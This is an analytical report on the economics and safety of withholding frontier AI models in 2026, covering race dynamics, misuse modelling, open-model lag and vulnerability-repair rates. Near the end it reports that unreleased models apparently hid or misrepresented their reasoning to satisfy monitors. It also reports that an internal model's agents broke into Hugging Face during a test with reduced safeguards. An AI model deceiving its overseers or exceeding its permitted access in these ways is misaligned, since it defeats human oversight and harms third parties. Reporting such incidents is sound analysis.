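A developer that waits may lose employees who want people to use their work, but in 2026 the more visible pressure came from current and former employees who wanted more caution. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists several senior people who had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, but doesn't give their reasons. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused some of its work in August.

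Anthropic faced similar pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. A company that recruits people by promising caution can also lose staff if it releases too early.

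On 30 November, when Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened and closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45, according to WPXI. This does not show that investors welcomed the delay. MSCI was adding the company to its global share indexes at that day's close, which forced funds that track those indexes to buy, according to Tech Trenches. Rumours had also circulated the weekend before that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. The company did not confirm them, and some experts thought they were exaggerated.

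The delay was not entirely new information either, because Anthropic had disclosed it in its October prospectus. The share price had already moved a great deal for other reasons. Anthropic's value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and later settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News. Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost, but the index purchases make that conclusion as uncertain as its opposite.

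### How close is the race?

How much a developer loses by delaying a release depends on how soon a competitor can offer something as good. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives scores for three leading models on the same version of the index.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Score | Time until a higher-scoring model came out |
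|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 57 | 19 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 58 | 36 days |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | 59 | Not known |

These leads lasted only weeks, but each was a single point, which few customers would notice. The dates also make competition look faster than it was for ordinary users. When Google announced Carbon, only selected cybersecurity companies could use it, so most Opus customers could not switch to it yet.

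Amodei estimated longer gaps, saying that the leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most and usually lead Chinese models by no more than six to 12 months. If a developer leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up almost half of its lead. Against a Chinese competitor six to 12 months behind, the same delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter. A developer's lead can also be much longer in one ability than in general performance. Amodei described Mythos as several months ahead, so its four-month delay would give up a far larger advantage than holding back a model one point ahead on an index.

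Google released several models that autumn while its competitors held some back. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that Google first showed Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September. Carbon followed on 28 October. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a reposted and openly critical commentary, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In the same weeks, OpenAI was working on a replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model.

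Google probably caught up more because of its own schedule than because other developers waited. It had announced in July that it was already pretraining Gemini 4, before OpenAI slowed Astra in August. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept selling new products. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* describes GPT-6.1 Terra, a mid-tier OpenAI model at half its predecessor's price, as a response to Carbon, although OpenAI released Terra two days before Carbon came out.

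Google also waited, though not for long. Engadget's *Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* reports that Google gave both Argon and Carbon to cyber defenders before the public. By 28 October Argon was in the Gemini app, four weeks after its first partners received it. If every leading developer gives defenders about a month of early access, each loses much less by waiting than it would if it were the only one to wait.

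### A two-firm example

Suppose two developers have each finished a similar model. Each has to decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to release it now or wait until its safeguards are better. The numbers below show how good each result is for the first developer, and the second faces the same choices.

| First developer's choice | If the rival waits | If the rival releases |
|---|---|---|
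| Wait | 3 | 1 |
| Release | 4 | 2 |
| Release, with an expected loss of 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Without the loss, a developer does better by releasing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival waits, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival releases. Both developers therefore release and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic warned of the same temptation in June, saying that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", according to Quartz (2026). It conceded that one company could pause more easily than many, but thought this would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going (The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*).

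The last row accounts for possible losses from accidents, lawsuits and lost trust after an early release. An expected loss of 1.5 could be a 10% chance of losing 15. Waiting is now better whatever the rival does, because 3 is more than 2.5 and 1 is more than 0.5. With these payoffs, any expected loss above 1 makes waiting the better choice. Developers take such losses seriously. The risks described in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* include possible lawsuits over harm caused by the company's models.

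But the example assumes that a developer that releases early bears the whole loss. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic told investors a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the entire industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. Suppose each early release still causes an expected loss of 1.5, but half of it falls on the other developer. If the rival waits, releasing early now gives 3.25 and waiting gives 3. If the rival releases early, releasing early gives 0.5 and waiting gives 0.25. Because each developer bears only half the loss it causes, both release early again and end up with 0.5 each.

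In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a fuller mathematical model in which several teams race to develop a powerful AI. Each team chooses how much safety work to do, which slows it down, and the winner's choice determines the chance of a disaster. They found that the danger can increase with more teams, greater hostility between them and, more surprisingly, more knowledge of each other's progress. A team that knows it is far ahead can take precautions and still expect to win, but two teams that know they are close have a reason to cut them. If the model is right, public rankings that show developers one point apart could encourage them to rush.

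Both models leave out a lot. Real developers choose again every few weeks, so one can keep waiting while a competitor waits and stop if it doesn't. They can also release a model with restrictions rather than releasing everything or nothing. Google can afford to lose sales that a smaller company needs. Training is much easier to hide from competitors than a release, so developers would find it easier to coordinate release dates than training dates. The two-firm table also omits the public's losses and benefits.

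### Commercial reasons to hold a model back

Waiting can also benefit a developer in ways unrelated to safety. Developers rarely mention these benefits in their announcements, so outsiders have to look for decisions that only one motive would explain. Mythos Preview is a useful case because its price, partners and the terms of its later release are public.

The most ordinary alternative explanation is a shortage of computing power. A developer without enough hardware for a popular new model has to limit access anyway, and calling the limit a safety measure sounds better. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview. The model's size is not public, but if it uses a trillion parameters for each token, processing a million input tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, two per parameter for each token. A modern chip doing 3 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would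 need about 11 minutes, which costs around 65 cents at $3.50 an hour.

Writing text costs more than reading it, and the model may be larger, but by this estimate even a model ten times the size would cost only about $6.50. So Mythos Preview was probably not too expensive to sell. The price could still reflect a shortage, because a developer with too few chips can charge more to reduce demand. Mythos Preview's developer could also have sold it to anyone willing to pay that price, rather than choosing customers based on the software they maintain.

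The $100 million in credits that Anthropic promised its partners is weak evidence that it had spare capacity. If the partners spent all of it on having the model read text, they would use about 740,000 hours of chip time by the same estimate, or roughly 1,000 chips for a month. That is little for a frontier developer, so Anthropic could have run the programme even if it lacked the hardware for a general release.

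The timing also fits a shortage of computing power. In April Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years starting in May, and it made further deals for computing power from May onwards. It released the public version of the model in June. The best evidence against a shortage is that Anthropic still restricted how people could use the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared that model, so they should have needed similar hardware, but Anthropic blocked risky requests in one and vetted the users of the other. More chips would not remove the reason for those restrictions. The restrictions support a safety motive in June, but they don't show that Anthropic had enough hardware in February.

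Amodei's account suggests that Anthropic had the capacity to serve Mythos in February. *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026) reports him saying that Anthropic originally planned the release for February and needed the extra time to develop protections. A company would not normally plan a release it could not serve. But he said this in October, while defending Anthropic against critics, so a capacity plan written before February would be much better evidence.

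A developer may also want to keep its best model for its own research. Selling the model lets competitors' engineers use it too, and serving customers takes up chips that could be used for experiments. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. That would be a strong reason to keep a model like Mythos private. A developer worried only about misuse by outsiders might also keep the model private, since its own staff are easier to supervise.

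The two motives are easier to tell apart when a developer restricts its own staff as well as its customers. OpenAI did this with Astra in August, but Anthropic did not announce its 14-day limit on using new models for research until November, long after Mythos Preview. However, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Google and Microsoft, which compete with it. They received it for security work, so they may not have been free to use it for research, but a company mainly concerned with keeping a strong model from its rivals would be unlikely to choose them as partners.

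Another possible motive is to prevent distillation, in which a competitor collects enough of a model's answers to train its own model and copy some of the original's abilities. Amodei said he did not consider this a serious commercial threat to Anthropic. He was more worried that a copy might inherit dangerous abilities without the safeguards. A developer trying to protect its product would limit how many answers anyone could collect on any subject, but Fable 5's safeguards mainly covered risky subjects and left ordinary programming and research answers available to copy. Commercial fear of distillation was therefore probably not the main reason for the delay. According to Constantin, Anthropic also refused to sell to companies under Chinese control, which could serve either a commercial or a safety purpose.

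A developer's wish to hide its methods explains unpublished weights and code better than it explains a withheld service. Users of a hosted model don't see how the developer trained it, although they can learn something from its speed, price and answers. They can learn little from the price. For example, the estimate of what Mythos Preview cost to run depends on a guess about the model's size. If secrecy were the reason for withholding a service, Anthropic would have had almost as much to hide in June as in February.

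Finally, calling a model too dangerous to release attracts attention. David Bau (2026) wrote that OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 had felt like theatre because the company had nothing at stake. GPT-2 was not a major product, and OpenAI gave up little revenue by withholding it. By 2026 a strong model could earn billions, so withholding one would be a much more expensive way to get publicity.

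凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) reports that Amodei first revealed in October that a model of this class had been ready in February. If Anthropic had wanted attention above all, it could have announced the model then, two months before it did. The April launch, with its famous partners and thousands of reported vulnerabilities, was good publicity, but a real danger would have produced the same headlines. The attention alone is therefore weak evidence about the motive, and independent confirmation of the vulnerabilities would be stronger evidence.

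The two months before the April launch are the hardest to explain, because defenders were not yet getting a head start from the delay. Anthropic may have been building safeguards, running short of chips and using the model for research at the same time.

### The race to the top

Amodei argues that caution can be good for business and can spread from one developer to another. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says Anthropic aims to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that developers compete on safety. Amodei calls this a race to the top. His November essay adds that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

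The mechanism depends partly on recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. In the two-firm example, this would add a reward for waiting. If visible caution were worth 0.6 and an early release carried an expected loss of 0.6, neither alone would make waiting the better choice, but both together would.

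Some practices have spread among developers. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators, and Google's early access for cyber defenders resembles what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Neither case proves that Anthropic's example was the cause. Google might have restricted access anyway, because its model had strong hacking ability and it was working with the US government on testing. Anthropic does not always lead, and in August, days after it said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, OpenAI paused some work.

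Mowshowitz, commenting on the November essay as thezvi, mainly objects that Anthropic's race to the "top" on practices is also a race to build stronger models. Anthropic has to build them to set an example as a leader, which pushes its competitors to build faster too. He considers its idea of the "top" "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the better practices don't make up for the extra speed. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, but says a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason not to insist on leading.

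They disagree about whether the practices that spread reduce risk by more than the faster competition increases it. Nobody has measured either effect. One reason for doubt is that practices should spread more easily when they don't slow a competitor down. A competitor can publish a risk report without giving up its position, but matching a six-week delay would set it back six weeks. Hours after Anthropic announced its delay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. The proposal responded to the same concern but did not commit OpenAI to postponing a model.

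Mowshowitz also worries that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a safety practice mattered to them, because they know what the company likes to hear. This could mislead other companies about what attracts staff. He thinks the effects are usually good, since a company may adopt a useful practice for a mistaken reason, but the company might also drop the practice after finding that it attracts few recruits.

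Other critics doubt that Anthropic gives up enough for the sake of caution. In October the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine of its actions, including huge purchases of computing power and changes to its safety commitments, and suggested that Anthropic's staff would have condemned OpenAI for the same things. Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had lost Anthropic money or part of its lead, including the Mythos delay. The two lists are compatible, because a company can make real sacrifices and still speed up the race. Anthropic has said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, a share competitors could match without slowing down much.

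## Does holding a capability back reduce harm?

Delaying a release reduces harm only if it keeps the capability from people who would misuse it or gives others time to prepare. If attackers can soon get an equally capable model elsewhere and defenders do little in the meantime, the delay mainly deprives everyone else of the capability, and it can still hurt the developer considerably.

### Marginal risk and disclosure

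In 2024 Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued that anyone assessing an open model should compare it with its substitutes. That comparison gives the marginal risk, which OpenAI considered for both GPT-2 and gpt-oss. According to a summary in Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), Kapoor's group said the benefits and harms of open models both arise because users can customise them and developers can barely monitor them.

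Marginal risk depends on who is using the model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the security expert Thomas Ptacek wrote that an open model from 2025 could do the same in most networks if someone built a suitable harness (quoted in Willison, 2026). This was an opinion, not a test result. If he is right, withholding a newer model does little to hinder a skilled attacker, though it could still greatly hinder someone who can't build the harness.

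Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked in 2020 whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. According to Commey's summary, they answered that this depends partly on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether defenders can absorb it and put a fix in place.

Software security has dealt with this problem for decades. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maintainers privately and publishes the details later, so they have time to fix it. Publishing the fix can also reveal the flaw. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, describes an example in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk*. Someone publicly fixed a bug in the logging software Log4j without realising it was a security problem. Once others noticed, everyone who used Log4j had to rush to install the fix before attackers reached them.

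Delaying release works less well for a powerful model than for a single software flaw. Once everybody has installed a fix, publishing the flaw does little damage. But a model can keep finding new flaws in new software, so releasing it may never become harmless.

### Who has to wait?

Commey starts from the premise that withholding a model delays some people more than others. A state agency might steal the weights, copy a hosted model through distillation, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. A volunteer who maintains software may have none of these options.

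Commey divides the people affected into three groups: sophisticated attackers, who look for a substitute if they can't get the model; opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to obtain; and defenders spread across many organisations. He assumes that sophisticated attackers and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a random time, and that their chance of finding one in the next week stays the same however long they have been looking. If the rate is λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years. His baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 13 and 17 months.

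Under these assumptions, the chance that a group still has no substitute for the model after t years is e^(−λt). Releasing the model immediately would therefore add q × e^(−λt) to the group's ability at that point, where q is how useful the model is to the group. If the model is equally useful to sophisticated attackers and defenders (q = 1), release adds 0.39 for the attackers after one year and 0.50 for the defenders, so withholding it would hold back defenders more. But release adds 1 for an opportunistic attacker who would never have found a substitute.

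The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do. In one of Commey's examples, attackers would need five years on average to find one, and defenders eight months. After a year, release then adds 3.7 times as much to attackers' ability as to defenders'.

Commey also calculates when it helps to give selected defenders a model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A head start works only if defenders have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the general release. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is

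μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The table applies this formula to two of Commey's sets of rates.

| Length of head start | Fast defenders, slower attackers (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95) | Slow defenders, fast attackers (μ = 0.5, λ = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | 32% | 6% |
| Four months | 50% | 9% |
| One year | 70% | 11% |
| No limit | 72% | 11% |

The first part of the formula, μ/(μ + λ), is the highest chance of success that a head start of any length can give. Only faster defenders or slower attackers would raise it. In the last column, even an unlimited head start fails eight times out of nine, because attackers find a substitute before defenders finish.

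### Which policy comes out best?

Commey then combines attacks, defence, ordinary benefits and permanent losses into a single score for each of four policies. He calculates the scores for his baseline values and for 2,048 other combinations, then repeats the calculations with wider ranges.

| Policy | Baseline score (higher is better) | Best policy, main ranges | Best policy, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
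| Access controlled by the developer | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Open weights with safeguards, immediately | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages show how often each policy wins among the numbers Commey chose, not how likely it is to be right. The change between the last two columns shows how much his choice of numbers affects the results. At the baseline, the best head start lasts 1.72 years, but he warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

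The ranking depends more on the level of opportunistic misuse than on the speed of sophisticated attackers. Controlled access ranks first in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse is in its lowest quarter and in 38.2% when it is in its highest. As the speed of sophisticated attackers rises from its lowest quarter to its highest, that share falls from 25.3% to 12.9%. A developer that withholds a model therefore needs to know how many amateurs the release would enable, as well as whether a hostile government already has something similar.

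Commey did not estimate the rates in his calculations from data, and he lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute. He also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. In practice, both can download a strong open model the day a company publishes it, and the advantage goes to whoever can put it to use first.

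Another assumption is that controlled access keeps opportunistic misuse at 4% of its level under minimally restricted release, even if other companies later publish equally capable models. This favours withholding, because amateurs could use those models too, so the protection should shrink over time. Commey also treats all controlled access as one policy, although selling a hosted model to millions of people is very different from offering it to 50 organisations.

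### How far behind are open models?

Open models are the easiest substitutes to track, because researchers can test them and compare them with older closed models.

| Comparison | Lag of open models |
|---|---|
| Epoch's general index, earlier estimate | 3 months |
| Epoch's general index, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch's cybersecurity index, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, cyber tests, January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
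| UK AI Security Institute, cyber tests, July 2026 | 4–7 months |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its general index. The four-month lag is an average and corresponds to a gap of 8 points on this index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch earlier estimated the lag at three months and the gap at 7 points, so the general gap has not clearly narrowed.

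Cybersecurity matters more for the decisions about Mythos and Astra, and open models lag further behind closed ones there. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open model on its cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matches closed models released six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months before. That is down from its earlier estimate of six to ten months, but Commey notes that the earlier figure came from internal tests with no public breakdown by model. The newer evidence on long attacks also covers only a handful of simulated networks.

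Open models may be further behind than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's general index, its estimated gap of four months would become nearly eight. The post also mentions that private tests could overstate the gap, because some hosting companies may run open models badly and lower the models' scores.

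Models with similar scores can differ in how many attackers are able to run them and how much they cost to use. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, so many people who can download it can't run it themselves. Other open models are cheap to use through a hosting service. The UK institute estimated that one long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices, although the institute did not use DeepSeek's own service.

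These lags are measured from a closed model's release, not from when its developer finishes it. If open developers work independently, every month a finished model goes unreleased shortens its lead over open models. But if they depend on copying the closed model's answers, they can't start until they have access to it, so a delay postpones their model too. The measured lags don't show which case applies.

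### An illustration: 17 weeks to repair software

Suppose a developer gives defenders a model that can find software flaws but withholds it from everyone else. An equally capable open model appears 17 weeks later, about the four-month lag in Epoch's general index. If defenders repair 10% of the remaining flaws each week, they will have repaired about 83% by then (1 − 0.9¹⁷). If they repair 2% a week, they will have repaired only about 29%.

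| Share of remaining flaws repaired each week | Repaired after 17 weeks | Repaired after 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29% | 45% |
| 4% | 50% | 71% |
| 10% | 83% | 96% |

The 30-week column is close to the seven-month cyber lag. At a repair rate of 2% a week, extending the delay from 17 to 30 weeks raises the share repaired from 29% to 45%. Doubling the repair rate raises it slightly higher in 17 weeks. When defenders are slow, a developer may therefore reduce harm more by paying for repairs than by waiting longer.

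A published repair protects users only once they install it. Gunnar Hellekson of the software company Red Hat told TechTarget that Fortune 500 companies take over 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. If everyone took that long, only repairs published in about the first 11 weeks would protect users by week 17. Those repairs would cover 69% of the flaws at the fast rate and 20% at the slow one.

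The illustration also treats all flaws as equally dangerous. Defenders can repair the most dangerous ones first, which would prevent more harm than the percentages suggest. But an attacker needs only one usable flaw in a particular target.

### Repairs under Project Glasswing

Anthropic publishes a count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the figures for 22 May in a message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for 2 November.

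| Date | Flaws reported to maintainers | Repairs published | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

Between these dates, maintainers published about 23 repairs a week, while the number of unrepaired reported flaws rose from about 1,500 to 4,460. If that number rose steadily, maintainers were repairing roughly 0.8% of the outstanding flaws each week, well below the slow rate in the illustration. At 0.8% a week, they would repair about 13% of the outstanding flaws in 17 weeks.

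This estimate is rough and makes the situation look worse than it is. Many of the reports were recent. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them directly to maintainers without an independent check, so some describe flaws that don't exist. Maintainers also choose not to fix some real bugs, such as those attackers are unlikely to be able to reach.

But the count also leaves out known flaws. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, and maintainers had received only 1,862 reports through that route. Anthropic says many confirmed bugs remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. In October it described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Linux developers faced the same problem before Glasswing began. LWN, a news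 site about Linux, reported that researcher Nicholas Carlini's team had more than 500 potentially exploitable crashes, each of which a person had to check.

The public count also doesn't include repairs that Glasswing's partners make to their own products. Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. A company with paid engineers and automatic updates can repair software much faster than a few volunteers, so the head start probably worked better for browsers than for small open-source projects.

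Critics have made the public record look worse than it is. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counts only 217 repairs among 37,966 findings, and just 15 new ones since September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared these figures with Anthropic's and explained that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the dashboard counts 629 published repairs. Repairs had not stalled, because the dashboard count had risen by 208 in about eight weeks, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) recorded in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

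The 37,966 candidates are also a poor denominator. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before anyone has checked it.

VulnCheck has stronger evidence about the burden on maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, assessed 25 of a group of 34 reports from Anthropic and decided that 19 described no vulnerability and six described low-severity ones. Garrity also found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Every exaggerated report takes time that a maintainer could spend on a serious one, so sending more reports can slow the repairs that a head start depends on.

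VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, which it takes as evidence that the danger was overstated. But a successful programme could also explain the low number, because maintainers had repaired many of these flaws before the details became public.

If the six-to-seven-month cyber lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open equivalent would have arrived in October or November. By then, maintainers had repaired about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Mythos was unusually strong, so its lead may have lasted longer. The open-source figures still suggest that the shortage of people to check and repair flaws limits the value of waiting more than the release date does.

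Red Hat and its owner IBM announced a $5 billion project in which 20,000 engineers will identify flaws and distribute tested repairs. In July, the White House announced a clearing house for flaws discovered by AI. Commey notes that the White House announcement included no figures for repair times or harm prevented.

### What waiting prevents

Delaying a model's release withholds its benefits as well as its dangers. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reports that a mathematician at Anthropic has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with the help of an unreleased Claude model. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of other mathematical problems. Mathematicians outside the companies can read published proofs, but they can't use these models on their own problems. A similar delay in medicine could postpone treatments.

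Developers can reduce this loss by publishing results, or by offering narrow products for science and business while keeping the general model internal. Outsiders would then get the benefits that the developer thought of, but not those that only a doctor, engineer or mathematician would think to try.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders during an emergency. After the July break-in, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. It first tried hosted frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. Staff then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open model they ran on their own servers, which also kept the evidence inside the company. Commey points out that this was one incident with no controlled comparison, so it doesn't show how often safeguards block legitimate work. Hugging Face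 recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted open model ready as a backup.

Withholding a model also limits independent research. If new problems first appear in the strongest models, most safety researchers will be studying systems that don't yet have them.

People with access to a restricted model gain an advantage over everyone else. They can find flaws in competitors' software, do research faster and learn what the next generation of products will do. Commey warns that a developer's interests may differ from the public's. Controlled access protects the developer's subscription revenue and keeps its customers dependent, whether or not the restriction improves security. A developer that earns this money but doesn't bear the losses of excluded defenders may restrict a model for too long. Conversely, a company may publish weights to weaken a competitor while others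 suffer the misuse.

These losses continue as long as the delay does, while the protection it provides tends to fall as substitutes appear. Commey analyses the extreme case, in which a hostile state already has an equal model. Withholding another one no longer affects that state, so it makes sense only if the amateur misuse and permanent losses it prevents outweigh the defence and other benefits it gives up. A developer should therefore review a delay whenever someone publishes a comparable model, instead of relying on its original reasons.

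### Withheld models are still in use

A model withheld from customers can still cause accidents when the developer's staff use it. According to Commey, OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack identified the main driver as IM1, an internal research model that no customer could access. Withholding IM1 from the public did not protect Hugging Face, because the danger came from the agents' actions in a test with reduced safeguards.

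Thieves can also steal a withheld model. This could be worse than the theft of a released one, because the thief might have a model without the hosted version's safeguards and with an ability that defenders have never been able to prepare for. In Commey's calculations, controlled access was the best policy in 25.8% of combinations when the possible losses from a failure of the controlled system, such as a theft, were in their lowest quarter, and in 12.7% when they were in their highest. A developer that withholds a model for safety therefore needs to protect its weights at least as well as those of the models it sells.

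The model can also help its developer build a stronger one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which suggests this is already happening. The think tank IFP reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 claiming that the companies were close to fully automating AI research and that this would pose serious risks. They wanted the US government to build the capacity to slow that automation through international coordination. The signatories know the work well, but their letter is a forecast, and full automation had not happened when they signed it.

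On 24 November Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Staff disagreed about whether the control problem could be solved, and were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only or even stop training new ones. The most advanced models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

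The report rests on more than two dozen unnamed sources, and readers can't tell how many had used the models or how many wanted a slowdown for other reasons. It also gives no test results showing how much stronger the models are. The companies' replies give it some support. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might hold back even when this was costly. Neither quoted reply denied the main claim, and Anthropic confirmed six days later that it had paused the general release of some frontier models.

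If companies kept their strongest models permanently for internal use, they would reduce misuse by customers, but the risks of accidents, theft and faster development would remain. They would also have less reason to build safeguards that work for millions of users. Outsiders would learn about the models mainly through announcements, leaks and accidents.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, to address the risk of faster development. According to The Straits Times, Dario Amodei believes that models can't yet build their successors without people but could do so "in the near future". He said that even a short wait would stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next one, and that Anthropic might extend the wait.

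The rule would have little effect at the current pace. If each generation takes 90 days to build, a 14-day wait makes the cycle at most 16% longer, and probably less, because engineers can keep using the previous model. If AI shortened the cycle to 10 days, the same wait would more than double it. However fast training became, the wait would allow at most 26 successive generations a year. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would lower that limit to between four and six.

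The wait therefore does more to limit the pace of future work than to slow current work. It also does little to prevent accidents or theft during the 14 days, since the weights already exist and staff may use the model for safety and security work. Separately, Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times. That delay should reduce the risk of accidents more directly, because fewer employees and automated systems can use the model.

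## Which promises and laws govern the timing of a release?

Anthropic imposed the 14-day wait on itself and can shorten or drop it. Most delays in 2026 rested on similar promises, made in policies that developers wrote and could change. Governments set fewer dates, but in June 2026 the US government forced a frontier model off the market three days after its release.

### Four safety frameworks

A safety framework sets out which safeguards a developer will have in place before it uses or releases a model with dangerous abilities. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) with the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

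| Developer | Before release | Who decides | If a rival moves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as today's, and a risk analysis for a significantly more capable model | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic promises to delay only in two narrow situations |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards for a model at the High level; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI may adjust its requirements, under conditions |
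| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A safety case for each critical capability level the model has reached | A corporate governance body | Google's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Meta, 2025 | No release at High risk until mitigations lower the risk; no further development at Critical | Senior leaders | The thresholds count only what the model uniquely makes possible |

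Developers rewrite these documents often, so the dates matter. Anthropic issued five versions of its own between February and July 2026. In August, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were reaching or approaching thresholds that largely date from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (2026).

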